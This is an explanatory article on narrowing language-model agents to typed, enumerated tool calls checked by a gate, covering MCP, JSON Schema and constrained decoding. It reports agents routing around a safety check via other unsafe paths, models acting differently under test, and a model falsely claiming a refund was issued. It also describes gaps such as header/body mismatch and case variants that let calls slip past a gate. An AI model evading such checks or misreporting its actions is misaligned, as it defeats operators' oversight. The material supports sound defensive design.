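# Typed and enumerated action spaces for language-model agents

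## How agents act, and the case for narrowing what they can do

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look things up in records. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, and the people who build the agent decide how large that set is. They can run any program the model writes, or they can limit the model to a fixed list of named operations, such as "cancel this booking" or "refund this many cents". The list makes the action space enumerated, because every operation is written down, and typed, because each input has a declared type such as integer or string. Ordinary software can then check an action before it happens and refuse it, but the agent can do only what is on the list.

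### From text to action

In each pass of the loop, the program sends the model a text containing its instructions, the user's request, a description of the available actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text. If that text requests an action, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again. If not, the program shows the text to the user and stops. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives a weather example. The application looks up the weather, then sends the model the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's request and the result, and the model answers that Paris is at 25C.

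The model only outputs text. When an agent removes a booking from an airline's database, a separate program reads that text and deletes the booking, so a check can run between the two steps.

Take an airline that runs a customer service agent with five operations:

- `get_booking(booking_id)` returns the details of a booking, including its price and status.
- `cancel_booking(booking_id)` cancels it.
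- `issue_refund(booking_id, amount_cents, reason)` pays money back to the customer.
- `send_message(customer_id, body)` sends the customer a message.
- `search_records(query)` searches the airline's records.

A customer who paid $300 for booking BK4471 wants to cancel it. The model could output free text, such as "please cancel BK4471", which a clerk reads and acts on or a script searches for a set pattern. The script misses the request when the wording doesn't match. The model could instead output a shell command or a program, such as an SQL database command that deletes the row for BK4471. The interpreter would also run that command without the condition on the booking number, which would delete every row in the table. A checker would have to work out what a program will do before it runs, and no general method can do this for every program.

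Some agents receive a screenshot and return click coordinates and keystrokes. An OpenAI help page, for example, lists a Computer Use tool alongside web search and file search. A checker evaluating a click has only two numbers, and their meaning depends on which button is at that point when the click happens.

The output could instead be a tool call with the name `cancel_booking` and the argument BK4471. A tool is a named operation that software offers to the agent, a tool call is a request to run it with particular arguments, and the catalogue is the list of tools the agent may call. A few lines of code can read the call, look up BK4471 and check whether the booking belongs to the customer who is asking.

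### One tool and one call

The tool call became the common form in two steps. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI let developers describe functions to two of its models, which it had trained to output a JSON object (a standard text format of named fields) with the arguments for a call (*Function calling and other API updates*). Simon Willison's blog note *OpenAI* likened the feature to the earlier ReAct pattern, in which developers prompted a model to alternate reasoning with requests for actions, then carried out those requests themselves.

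Each application still needed its own connection to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardised that connection. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A server offers tools, and a client inside the agent program requests the list with `tools/list` and invokes a tool with `tools/call`. The protocol's July 2026 release post put monthly downloads of its main code libraries at close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts include automated builds, so they are a better measure of how many software projects depend on the protocol than of how many agents use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the company's own directory.

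In the protocol's format, the airline's refund tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay back part or all of the price of a booking.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id":   { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "reason":       { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
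    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool to the server. The model uses the `description`, which is written in prose, to decide whether the tool fits the request. The `inputSchema` is a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts, written in JSON Schema. It declares three arguments with their types, requires all of them and forbids any others. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, also allows a schema for the results and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat those annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

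A call to the tool, leaving out the envelope that carries the protocol version and a request number, is shorter:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "booking_id": "BK4471",
      "amount_cents": 30000,
      "reason": "Customer cancelled within 24 hours"
    }
  }
}
```

`method` marks the request as a tool call, `params.name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` contains the declared inputs, which the server must validate before it acts. If the tool does not exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool exists but a value is unacceptable, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. The client should pass this result to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

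A refund schema that requires an integer accepts both 30000 and 3000000, because it specifies the form of a refund but not what the customer paid. Schemas also differ a great deal between tools that do the same job. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, collected the published descriptions of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 entries named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them. A rule written for one of these tools will often not fit the next. They also point out that the model sees only the server's name and the tool's name, description and schema, not the tool's implementation. A checker that works from the same listing therefore cannot verify that the code behind `get_booking` only reads data.

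The format does not by itself make an action space narrow, either. One example on the protocol's page is `execute_sql`, a tool whose main argument is a string that can contain any SQL. OpenAI's guide describes custom tools that take free text. An agent with such a tool can make well-formed tool calls and still do nearly everything a program could do. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the post that announced a way to force a model's output to match a schema, includes a narrower sample tool. It also queries a database, but its schema allows only one table, seven named columns and six comparison operators. Both database tools are typed, but only the OpenAI sample's schema limits which parts of the database a query can touch.

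### What the narrowing is for

The case for a small, checkable action space is part of a larger proposal about AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in very capable systems, because testers can miss a failure and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They propose a quantitative guarantee with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The verifier may examine the AI's output instead of the AI, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone being able to interpret the model's internals. Their examples include household robots and medical diagnosis. An airline's refund desk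 is a much simpler case. Its world model is the booking database plus an account of what each tool does to it, its specification is a handful of hand-written rules, and its verifier is the code that checks each call against those rules. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If that model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real-world probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system meets the specification. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps.

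The code that does the comparing has a precedent in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. The panel's answer centred on the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must run on every reference, since any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two properties hold. The panel assessed a Honeywell system of the day against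 these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement suspended, even when acting for a user. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

An agent's counterpart to the monitor is a gate, software outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Anderson's access lists record that a user may read a file or execute a program. A gate on typed calls can also check the arguments, so it can allow a $300 refund and block a $30,000 one.

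### Five premises

The argument for narrowing what agents can do has five premises. Its conclusion is that an airline can rule out certain harms, and still serve its customers, without understanding the model at all.

1. Every effect passes through a listed tool. The agent has no shell, no browser and no other route to the bookings or the money.
2. What the gate reads is what the system executes. If the gate approves 30,000 cents on BK4471, the payment system pays 30,000 cents on BK4471.
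3. Conditions on calls and state can express the harms that matter. State here means the contents of the airline's systems at the time, and "refunds on a booking never exceed the price paid" is a condition of the right kind.
4. The checks hold for sequences, not only for single calls. Two refunds of $200 each pass a rule that compares one refund with the $300 price, and together they overpay by $100.
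5. The catalogue is enough for the work. Somebody will ask to correct a misspelled name on a ticket, and none of the five tools does that.

Premises 1 to 4 support the part of the conclusion about safety, and premise 5 supports the part about usefulness. Premise 5 is needed because an agent with an empty catalogue would satisfy the other four but could not do anything useful.

Premise 1 depends mostly on how the airline deploys the agent, and it is easy to break by adding one convenient tool that runs code. Premise 2 can fail under the current protocol, though it looks almost trivial. Since the July 2026 release, HTTP requests have had to carry the tool's name in a header as well as in the body, so that a gateway can authorise traffic without opening the body. Such a gateway approves the header while the server acts on the body, so the premise holds only if something rejects requests in which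 the two disagree. Servers can also have chosen arguments copied into headers. In the `execute_sql` example, the copied argument is the region where the query will run, and a gateway that checks only headers would approve the region without reading the SQL, which stays in the body.

The evidence on the other premises is thinner and less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the intended meaning. This bears on premise 3, but the benchmark measures machine translation, and an airline's staff can write the refund rule by hand. Some rules are hard to write even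 by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a rule against a chatbot ever giving harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation. The same difficulty applies to `send_message`, but largely not to `issue_refund`.

The survey's most striking figure on premises 4 and 5 comes from a study of agents that carry out customer transactions. A check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax, and stress that its size is very uncertain because it rests on a single study that nobody has yet replicated. The mechanism is plausible, though, because the protocol encourages clients to return errors to the model so that it will try something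 else.

The worry that a fixed catalogue may not be enough is also the oldest of these. Anderson's panel thought a secure query system was feasible on the machines of 1972 if users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. But seven of the ten Air Force commands that described their needs to the panel listed general programming as a requirement.

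## What a typed tool call guarantees, and what it leaves open

A gate can apply a rule only to what it can read, so the argument for narrowing an agent's actions depends on how much a single tool call contains. People often use "structured" for three different properties of an interface: typing, enumeration, and checkability. The airline's tools are typed because their arguments are declared, and enumerated because their operations are listed. An interface is checkable if a program can decide whether a call is acceptable from the call itself and records the program can look up.

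A chess move has all three properties. A tool `move(from, to)` takes two squares, plus a piece when a pawn promotes. The board has 64 squares, so a full list of pairs of different squares has 4,032 entries. A program that stores the current position can check at once whether a move is legal, because the rules of chess are exact, but it can't so easily tell whether the move is good. Checking a call always requires a rule to check it against. For the airline's refunds, a program can compare the amount with the price, but it can't confirm from the call that the customer was ill.

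`click(x, y)` is also typed and enumerated, with 2,073,600 possible clicks on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. But a gate can't judge a click from its coordinates alone, because a click at (812, 440) might land on "Cancel" now and on "Pay now" after the page reloads. The difficulty is this changing effect rather than the number of possible clicks, since a gate can check `amount_cents` even though it accepts any integer. A gate can get further by querying the browser for the element at that point, which turns the click into something closer to `press("Pay now")`. The check then depends on a label that the page's author wrote and on the page not changing between the check and the click.

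`run_shell(command)` is a single tool with one string argument, so its type can be declared in one line and it takes up one entry in a list of tools. That entry covers deleting files, sending mail and installing software, and a command is as hard to judge in advance as any other program. OpenAI's example of a custom tool is the Python equivalent, `code_exec`, whose whole description is "Executes arbitrary Python code." An interface can also be typed without being enumerated. A Java compiler checks the type of every argument in a program, but the programmer can define new operations, so nobody can list them all in advance.

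Model providers' strict modes cover argument types and tool names, but they don't make a click or a shell command checkable. Anthropic's API rejects requests that turn on strict mode for its computer and browser toolsets, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*.

### How a schema becomes a constraint

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one according to those probabilities. Any token can come next, including a misplaced curly bracket. Training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated schemas scored 93% on its own schema-following benchmark. The score rose to 100% with constrained decoding, which allows the software to draw only tokens that fit a grammar.

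Constrained decoding has four steps:

1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid.
2. Before each token, it works out from the grammar and the text so far which tokens can come next. In OpenAI's example, the schema requires an object with one numeric field called `value`. An opening curly bracket is valid at the start, but not once the output has reached `{"val`.
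3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. Engineers call this filter a mask.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws from them.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of tokens the grammar allows at that point, the new probability of an allowed token is p(t) divided by the sum of p(s) over all s in A. OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which generally can't describe unlimited nesting and so have trouble with schemas that refer to themselves.

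A small enumeration shows what the mask does. Suppose the airline replaces the free-text `reason` in `issue_refund` with two allowed values, `delay` and `duplicate`, the second for a customer who booked twice by mistake. The grammar is a single rule that allows only these two values. A customer asks for a refund because the airline denied her boarding, and neither value fits. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the quotation marks around the value.

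| Text so far | Next token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `de` | 0.90 | 0.9375 |
| nothing | `du` | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| nothing | all others | 0.04 | 0 |
| `de` | `nied` | 0.95 | 0 |
| `de` | `lay` | 0.04 | 1 |
| `de` | all others | 0.01 | 0 |
| `du` | `plicate` | 0.90 | 1 |
| `du` | all others | 0.10 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model writes `denied` with probability 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and `delay` with probability 0.90 × 0.04, or 3.6%. With the mask, it writes `delay` 93.75% of the time, because the mask allows `de` as the start of a listed value and then allows only `lay`. The call is valid, but the airline's records now contain a delay that never happened.

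The airline would also get a different result if it let the model write freely and discarded invalid answers until a valid one came up. Only 9% of answers are valid (3.6% `delay` and 5.4% `duplicate`), so that method would need about 11 attempts on average and would return `duplicate` 60% of the time. The results differ because the mask filters one token at a time, without accounting for how likely each token is to lead to a valid answer.

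OpenAI warns developers that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and will make up values to do so. The company suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a fixed sentence in that case. For the airline, the simplest fix is to add a third value, `other`, though the model still has to choose it.

### Where the guarantee stops

Anthropic tells developers in its page on strict tool use that the setting removes the need to validate and retry tool calls. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which covers the same mechanism, lists three exceptions. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the API still returns its normal success code. If the output reaches the token limit, it stops there, even if it is incomplete. Enumerated values may also come back with different capitalisation, so that a schema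 listing "Conversation topic 3" yields "Conversation Topic 3". Software can detect refusals and truncation from the stop reason, but there is no such signal for the capitalisation error, which Anthropic confirms also affects strict tools.

For a gate, this small error can matter more than the other two. Suppose refunds for the reason "Medical emergency" need a person's approval, and the call contains "Medical Emergency". A rule that compares the strings exactly doesn't match, and the refund goes through without approval. If the rule instead listed the reasons that may proceed automatically, it would block the call and the agent would have to retry. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values and to avoid values that differ only in case.

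OpenAI's guide to the feature lists the same exceptions for refusals and truncation, adds interruption by a content filter, and warns that the values themselves can be wrong. Strict mode can also fail to apply without raising an error. When a developer leaves the setting out, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces tries to convert the schema into strict form and, if that fails, falls back to best effort. The only sign is `strict: false` in the response. The other interface is non-strict unless the developer turns strict mode on. For models that customers have fine-tuned on their own data, strict mode switches off whenever the model makes several calls in one turn.

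An April 2026 version of Google's function-calling guide guarantees that calls fit the schema in the mode that forces the model to call a tool, and in a preview mode that allows either a call or prose. It gives no such guarantee for the default mode. For formatted answers, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced guaranteed adherence to a schema, while Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers always to validate the values in their own application. These statements are compatible because a value can have the right type and still be false.

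Two settings that developers choose for other reasons leave further gaps. Claude can save time by streaming a tool's arguments to the application as it generates them, but AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* cautions that the JSON may then be invalid or incomplete. Strict mode governs the form of a call but not whether the model makes one. Under the default setting the model may answer in prose, and the schema does not prevent it from telling a customer that her refund is on its way when it has made no call. A developer who needs both a call and the correct form has to combine strict mode with a setting that requires some tool call, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains.

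The grammars also have size limits. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request, with a combined total of 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters of union type (a string or null, say), and it stops compiling after 180 seconds. Optional parameters make a grammar harder to compile because each can be present or absent, and 24 of them can combine in about 16.8 million ways. OpenAI allows 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enumerated values per schema, and requires every field to be present. Developers can emulate an optional field there with a union with null, so a schema with 17 such fields would pass at OpenAI but exceed Anthropic's limit on unions. Google says that its API may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, but gives no numbers. The airline's five tools fit easily within these limits. A company that sends Claude 60 tools in one request would have to leave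 40 of them non-strict, and Anthropic recommends saving strict mode for the tools where a violation would cause real problems.

A gate should therefore repeat the whole check itself. It has to read the stop reason before the arguments. If a refund of 30000 cents is cut off after three digits and a lenient parser adds the missing bracket, the call becomes a refund of 300 cents, which passes the schema if the amount is the last field. The gate then has to validate the call against the full schema, including rules that the provider's grammar leaves out, such as minimum values in Anthropic's case. If it matches "Medical Emergency" to the listed "Medical emergency", it has to pass on the listed spelling. Otherwise it approves one string and the payment system receives another, which breaks premise 2.

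These checks add little time, since validating a short piece of JSON is much faster than generating it. They also fit the requirements that Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor. The provider's decoding software falls short of those requirements because the airline cannot inspect or test it, and because it has no control over calls that reach the booking system from other clients.

### Valid calls that achieve nothing

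A call that passes even a perfect schema check may still not help with the task. Sigdel and Baral (2026) try to measure this difference in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. They distinguish interface misuse, a call that violates the tool's declared inputs, from semantic misuse, a call that satisfies them but is unproductive or wrong for the task. They also count execution failures, in which a valid call fails because, for example, the file it names does not exist.

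The researchers built a simulated software-maintenance environment with logs, performance metrics, configuration files and a small code repository. An agent had to diagnose or repair a fault within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. One group of runs described the tools in prose, a second used JSON Schema, and a third used JSON Schema and returned field-by-field error messages after each invalid call. The researchers generated the prose and the schemas from the same source so that both contained the same information. To identify semantic misuse, they wrote out acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted the valid calls that fitted none of them.

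The pilot used eight tasks, three random seeds and one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, which is tiny by current standards at about half a billion parameters. Of the 288 planned runs, 12 timed out and none of the other 276 succeeded. Average invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 with prose to 3.72 with schemas, and execution failures fell from 0.54 to zero, but semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The abstract reports only that schemas did not reduce semantic misuse.

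Part of that rise follows from the definitions, because a call has to be valid before it can count as semantic misuse. The three kinds of failure add up to an average of 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, and the four step limits average seven steps. If the categories don't overlap, nearly every step failed in both cases, and the schemas mainly changed the kind of failure. The detailed error messages didn't change any of the three averages.

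This is weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy now. Because there were no successes, the study can't show whether schemas help or hurt task success, the measure that matters most, as Sigdel and Baral acknowledge. The seeds may also add little variety, because the researchers used deterministic decoding. The schemas were only descriptions for the model to read. Constrained decoding would have removed most of the remaining invalid calls, but it would not have helped a model that can't diagnose the fault choose which log to search. A stronger model would presumably choose better calls under any of the three descriptions, and the pilot can't show how much of the difference between them would remain.

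### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

In the worked example above, the model's most likely answer was true, but its constrained answer was false. Whether this happens often enough to make models worse at reasoning has been disputed since 2024, when Tam and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions do harm. The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal. Castillo, a developer who had read both, ran his own benchmarks and reported in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* that GPT-4o-mini did worse on some tasks with structured outputs, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear. Both models date from 2024, so these mixed results leave the question open for current models.

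Providers' advice partly supports this worry. OpenAI lets developers write a grammar for the text that a custom tool accepts, but warns that a complicated grammar can push the model "out of distribution", into text unlike its training data. The output then becomes very long or repetitive, and is valid but wrong. OpenAI's older JSON mode enforces valid JSON without any particular schema. If the model isn't told to write JSON, it may produce spaces and line breaks until it reaches the token limit, because JSON permits any amount of blank space between elements and so the mask never stops it.

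A more ordinary risk is that the format makes the model answer before it has worked anything out. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so a calculation written after the answer cannot improve it. OpenAI's 2024 post recommends a separate field for reasoning and puts it before the answer in its sample schema, and OpenAI's models fill in fields in schema order. Anthropic puts required fields first and optional ones after them. A developer who moves such a schema to Anthropic and makes only the reasoning field optional will get the answer first.

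Agents are less exposed than programs that ask for a whole answer in JSON. Current models often reason before they make a call, and Google reports that this significantly improves their calls. Claude also often writes a comment to the user first. The strict setting applies to the tool's arguments, so it constrains a few dozen tokens after any reasoning or comment. For the refund tool, the remaining precaution is to add a short required explanation field before `amount_cents`. The explanation should be short because Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal.

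## What JSON Schema can and cannot say about arguments

A gate that validates every call against the full schema enforces only the rules in that schema. The `issue_refund` schema shown earlier just defines three fields and their types and bans extra fields. JSON Schema can express many more rules, but not the one that matters most to the airline, that a refund never exceeds the price paid.

### The language through one tool

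A schema is itself a JSON object. Its entries, called keywords, each test some part of the call. A stricter schema for the refund tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "booking_id":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^BK[0-9]{4}$" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 200000 },
    "reason":       { "enum": ["delay", "duplicate", "other"] },
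    "details":      { "type": "string", "minLength": 10 }
  },
  "required": ["booking_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if":   { "properties": { "reason": { "const": "other" } } },
  "then": { "required": ["details"] }
}
```

The `pattern` is a regular expression whose first and last characters anchor it to the start and end of the string. Without them, any text containing a booking number would pass. `minimum` and `maximum` keep the refund between one cent and $2,000, and `enum` lists the allowed reasons. `if` and `then` make `details` required when the reason is `other`.

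Two JSON Schema defaults are easy to overlook. Most keywords test only values of their own type, so a field constrained only by `minimum` accepts any string. Undeclared fields also pass unless the schema forbids them. The first example in *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) is a schema for trees that declares two fields, `data` and `children`, and it accepts an object that misspells both names.

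Other keywords combine schemas. `anyOf` accepts a value that fits at least one of several schemas, `allOf` requires it to fit all of them, and `not` accepts any value that a given schema rejects. If the airline paid refunds either to a card or as a voucher, `anyOf` could hold one branch that requires a card reference and another that requires an email address. The conditional "if A then B" is shorthand for `anyOf` with the branches "not A" and "B". `$ref` points to a schema defined elsewhere, so all the airline's tools can share one definition of a booking number. A schema can also point to itself, which a search tool needs if its filters can contain other filters.

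### Four kinds of rule

The rules that a developer might want differ in what a checker has to know to apply them.

| Rule | Depends on | Can a schema express it? |
|---|---|---|
| A refund is between $0.01 and $2,000 | One value | Yes, with a range |
| A card refund needs a card reference, and a voucher needs an email address | A choice between shapes | Yes, with `anyOf` |
| Check-out is after check-in | A relation between two fields | Only by spelling out cases |
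| A refund is at most the price paid | The airline's records | Not in a fixed schema |

*JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal grammar for the language in which no operator takes another field's value as its limit. Nearly every operator compares a value with a constant written in the schema. The exception is `uniqueItems`, which compares the items of an array with each other. An airline could use it to reject a flight from Paris to Paris by passing the two airports as one array, but it tests only whether items are equal, not whether one is greater than another.

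Suppose the airline adds a tool `book_hotel(check_in, check_out)` for stays in 2027. The year has 365 dates, so there are 365 × 364 / 2 = 66,430 pairs in which check-out comes later. A schema can accept these pairs with 364 `anyOf` branches, one for each check-in date from 1 January to 30 December. The first branch accepts 1 January with any of the 364 later dates, and the last accepts 30 December with 31 December.

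If each branch tests the two fields separately, a flat list needs at least 364 branches, one for each one-night stay. A branch that accepted both the night of 1 January (in on the 1st, out on the 2nd) and the night of 2 January (in on the 2nd, out on the 3rd) would also accept check-in and check-out both on the 2nd. Any two one-night stays in the same branch would cause a similar error.

In a programming language the rule is `check_out > check_in`. Nesting reduces the JSON Schema version to 53 branches, all written as patterns on the date string. Eleven cover check-in in an earlier month than check-out. For stays within one month, an `allOf` combines 12 branches for "same month" with 30 for "earlier day". But Claude's strict mode rejects an `allOf` that combines several schemas when one of them directly contains an `anyOf`. The flat version, which lists every later date in every branch, contains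 66,430 check-out values, and OpenAI's limit is 1,000 enumerated values per schema. Both versions stop working at the end of 2027.

Even a long schema cannot spell out the refund rule in advance, because the limit varies by booking (it is $300 for BK4471) and new bookings arrive all day. A validator has access only to the call and the schema, so it cannot look up the limit.

### Checking a call and comparing two schemas

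Checking one call against a schema is normally quick. In classical JSON Schema (up to Draft 7), validation is P-complete, so it takes at most polynomial time in the combined size of the schema and the call. Attouche and colleagues proved that validation under Draft 2020-12 is PSPACE-complete. Unless P equals PSPACE, which few theorists expect, no algorithm can validate every call against every schema under that draft in polynomial time.

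A dynamic reference in JSON Schema is a pointer whose target depends on which schemas the validator has already passed through. A developer can use one to define a general tree and later tighten the rule for every node from a separate schema. Ordinary references can replace dynamic ones, but the schema may grow exponentially.

An airline that writes its own schemas can mostly ignore this result. For a fixed schema, validation time is polynomial in the size of the call, and a refund tool doesn't need dynamic references. The result matters more to a client that loads schemas from servers it doesn't control, because the schema's author controls how hard it is to check. Attouche and colleagues also found that many established validators take exponential time on some schemas for which a fast method exists. A gate should therefore limit validation time and block any call that exceeds the limit.

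When a tool changes, the harder question is whether its new schema admits calls that the old one refused. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that can run commands. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a timeout, and refused any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a third argument, `shell`, which could be any string. Every old call still worked, so the update was harmless by the usual standard of software compatibility. But a rule that blocks dangerous commands as one shell interprets them may miss the same danger in another, so whoever wrote the rule needs to know about the change.

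To check whether a new schema accepts any calls that the old one rejects, a program can look for a value that satisfies `allOf` of the new schema and `not` the old one. If the old maximum refund was 200,000 cents and the new one is 500,000, then 200,001 is such a value. If no such value exists, the old schema accepts everything the new one does, and rules written for the old calls cover all the new ones.

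Containment is harder to check than validation because it concerns every possible call, not just one. For classical JSON Schema without `uniqueItems`, containment is EXPTIME-complete. So is satisfiability (whether any value fits a schema), because each problem can be turned into the other. Neither problem can be solved in polynomial time, since some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution. For recursive schemas that use `uniqueItems`, the known upper bound is doubly exponential.

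Existing checkers can fail, as Baazizi and colleagues describe. The tool `jsonsubschema`, for example, uses rules to compare schemas piece by piece. It is fast, but it misses some cases where one schema contains another. Suppose one schema allows `reason` to be `delay` or `duplicate`, and another has two `anyOf` branches, one for each reason. Both accept the same calls, but the tool misses that the second contains the first, because it compares the first with each branch separately and neither branch alone contains it.

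The other method searches systematically for a counterexample. It can settle every case in principle, but it first has to rewrite "not the old schema" as a list of alternatives, which can have mⁿ entries if the old schema allows n shapes with m fields each. For 12 shapes of 5 fields, that is about 244 million entries. This method hit a ten-minute limit in 13% to 90% of cases on several collections derived from real schemas.

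Baazizi and colleagues propose an algorithm that tries the quick, rule-based comparison first and runs the full search only if that comparison fails. They argue that it is as fast as the rules wherever the rules succeed. One of their test collections has 1,056 pairs of successive versions of published schemas. Containment held in 789 pairs and failed in 153, and the other 114 had no reference answer.

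Evidence on how often agents' tool schemas widen comes from Ameur and colleagues, who compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers, 604 releases in all. They found 580 schema changes that kept every old call valid, and 412 of those also made new calls valid. Many were harmless, such as a new page limit. By the researchers' own review, at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Most of the changes of this kind that a filter on argument names flagged came from two packages, so the sample can't support a rate for MCP servers in general.

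They also examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that prompts the user to approve a tool again when its schema widens, though they could not determine this for two of them. Prompting at every schema change would have produced 1,197 prompts over these releases, compared with 645 under their containment-based rule. The rule depends on the accuracy of its containment checker, and in their tests plain `jsonsubschema` wrongly reported containment for 37 of 314 pairs that had a counterexample.

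A gate can avoid most of this by keeping a copy of the schema its rules were written for and validating every call against that copy. A call with the new `shell` argument then fails until someone reviews the update. This check does not catch a change to the default value the server fills in for an omitted argument, because the call itself looks the same as before.

### What the providers enforce

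Constrained decoding supports only part of JSON Schema, and which part varies by company. The table compares the lists of supported features published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google's list is for formatted answers and may not match tool calls in every detail.

| Feature | Claude | OpenAI models | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric ranges | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| String lengths | Refused | Not listed | Not listed |
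| Patterns on strings | Accepted if simple | Accepted | Not listed |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| `not` | Refused | Not listed | Not listed |

Gemini did not support ranges or self-reference until November 2025, when Google extended its support for JSON Schema. Such omissions look more like engineering choices than limits of constrained decoding. *Supported JSON Schema Features*, the vendor .txt's account of its own constrained-decoding software, lists ranges, string lengths, unlimited recursion, `not` and conditionals as supported, but not `uniqueItems` or dynamic references.

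Claude and OpenAI return an error for a schema they don't support. Google's cloud platform processes the request and ignores the unsupported field, according to Google Cloud's *Structured output*. A developer there can write a limit into the schema that isn't enforced and get no warning.

Anthropic's client libraries work around constraints that the API doesn't support. Most of their helpers remove such a constraint from the schema before sending it and write it into the field's description, so a maximum of 200,000 becomes a note that the model can read. Helpers that validate responses then check the answer against the original schema. The function `transform_schema()` only rewrites the schema, so unless the developer's own code checks the reply, the maximum is just a hint to the model.

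The Python and TypeScript kits also handle dictionaries badly. They convert a dictionary, which has no fixed list of keys, into an object with no declared fields, so Claude can return only an empty object. Anthropic recommends using an array of key-value pairs instead, but the schema it suggests allows duplicate keys.

### Rules outside the schema

The most direct remedy is a validator in ordinary code. Pydantic, a Python library that Google's and Anthropic's examples both use, lets a developer attach a rule to a type:

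```python
class HotelStay(BaseModel):
    check_in: date
    check_out: date

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def dates_in_order(self):
        if self.check_out <= self.check_in:
            raise ValueError("check_out must be after check_in")
        return self
```

Five lines of code replace the 364 branches. But the schema that Pydantic generates from this class contains the two dates without the rule about their order, so the rule reaches the model only through a description or an error message. Comparing versions also becomes harder, because no general method can decide whether one arbitrary program accepts every input that another accepts. For two schemas this can be decided, though it takes a lot of computation.

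Expression languages can state rules that schemas cannot, without being full programming languages. Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) has comparisons, arithmetic and tests over lists, but no open-ended loops, so every expression finishes. In CEL, the hotel rule is `args.check_out > args.check_in`, which works on date strings because dates in year-month-day order sort correctly as text. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, lets developers attach CEL rules to its schemas to compare fields in this way. Since a CEL rule is text, the airline can store it beside the schema, and a gate written in another language can apply it.

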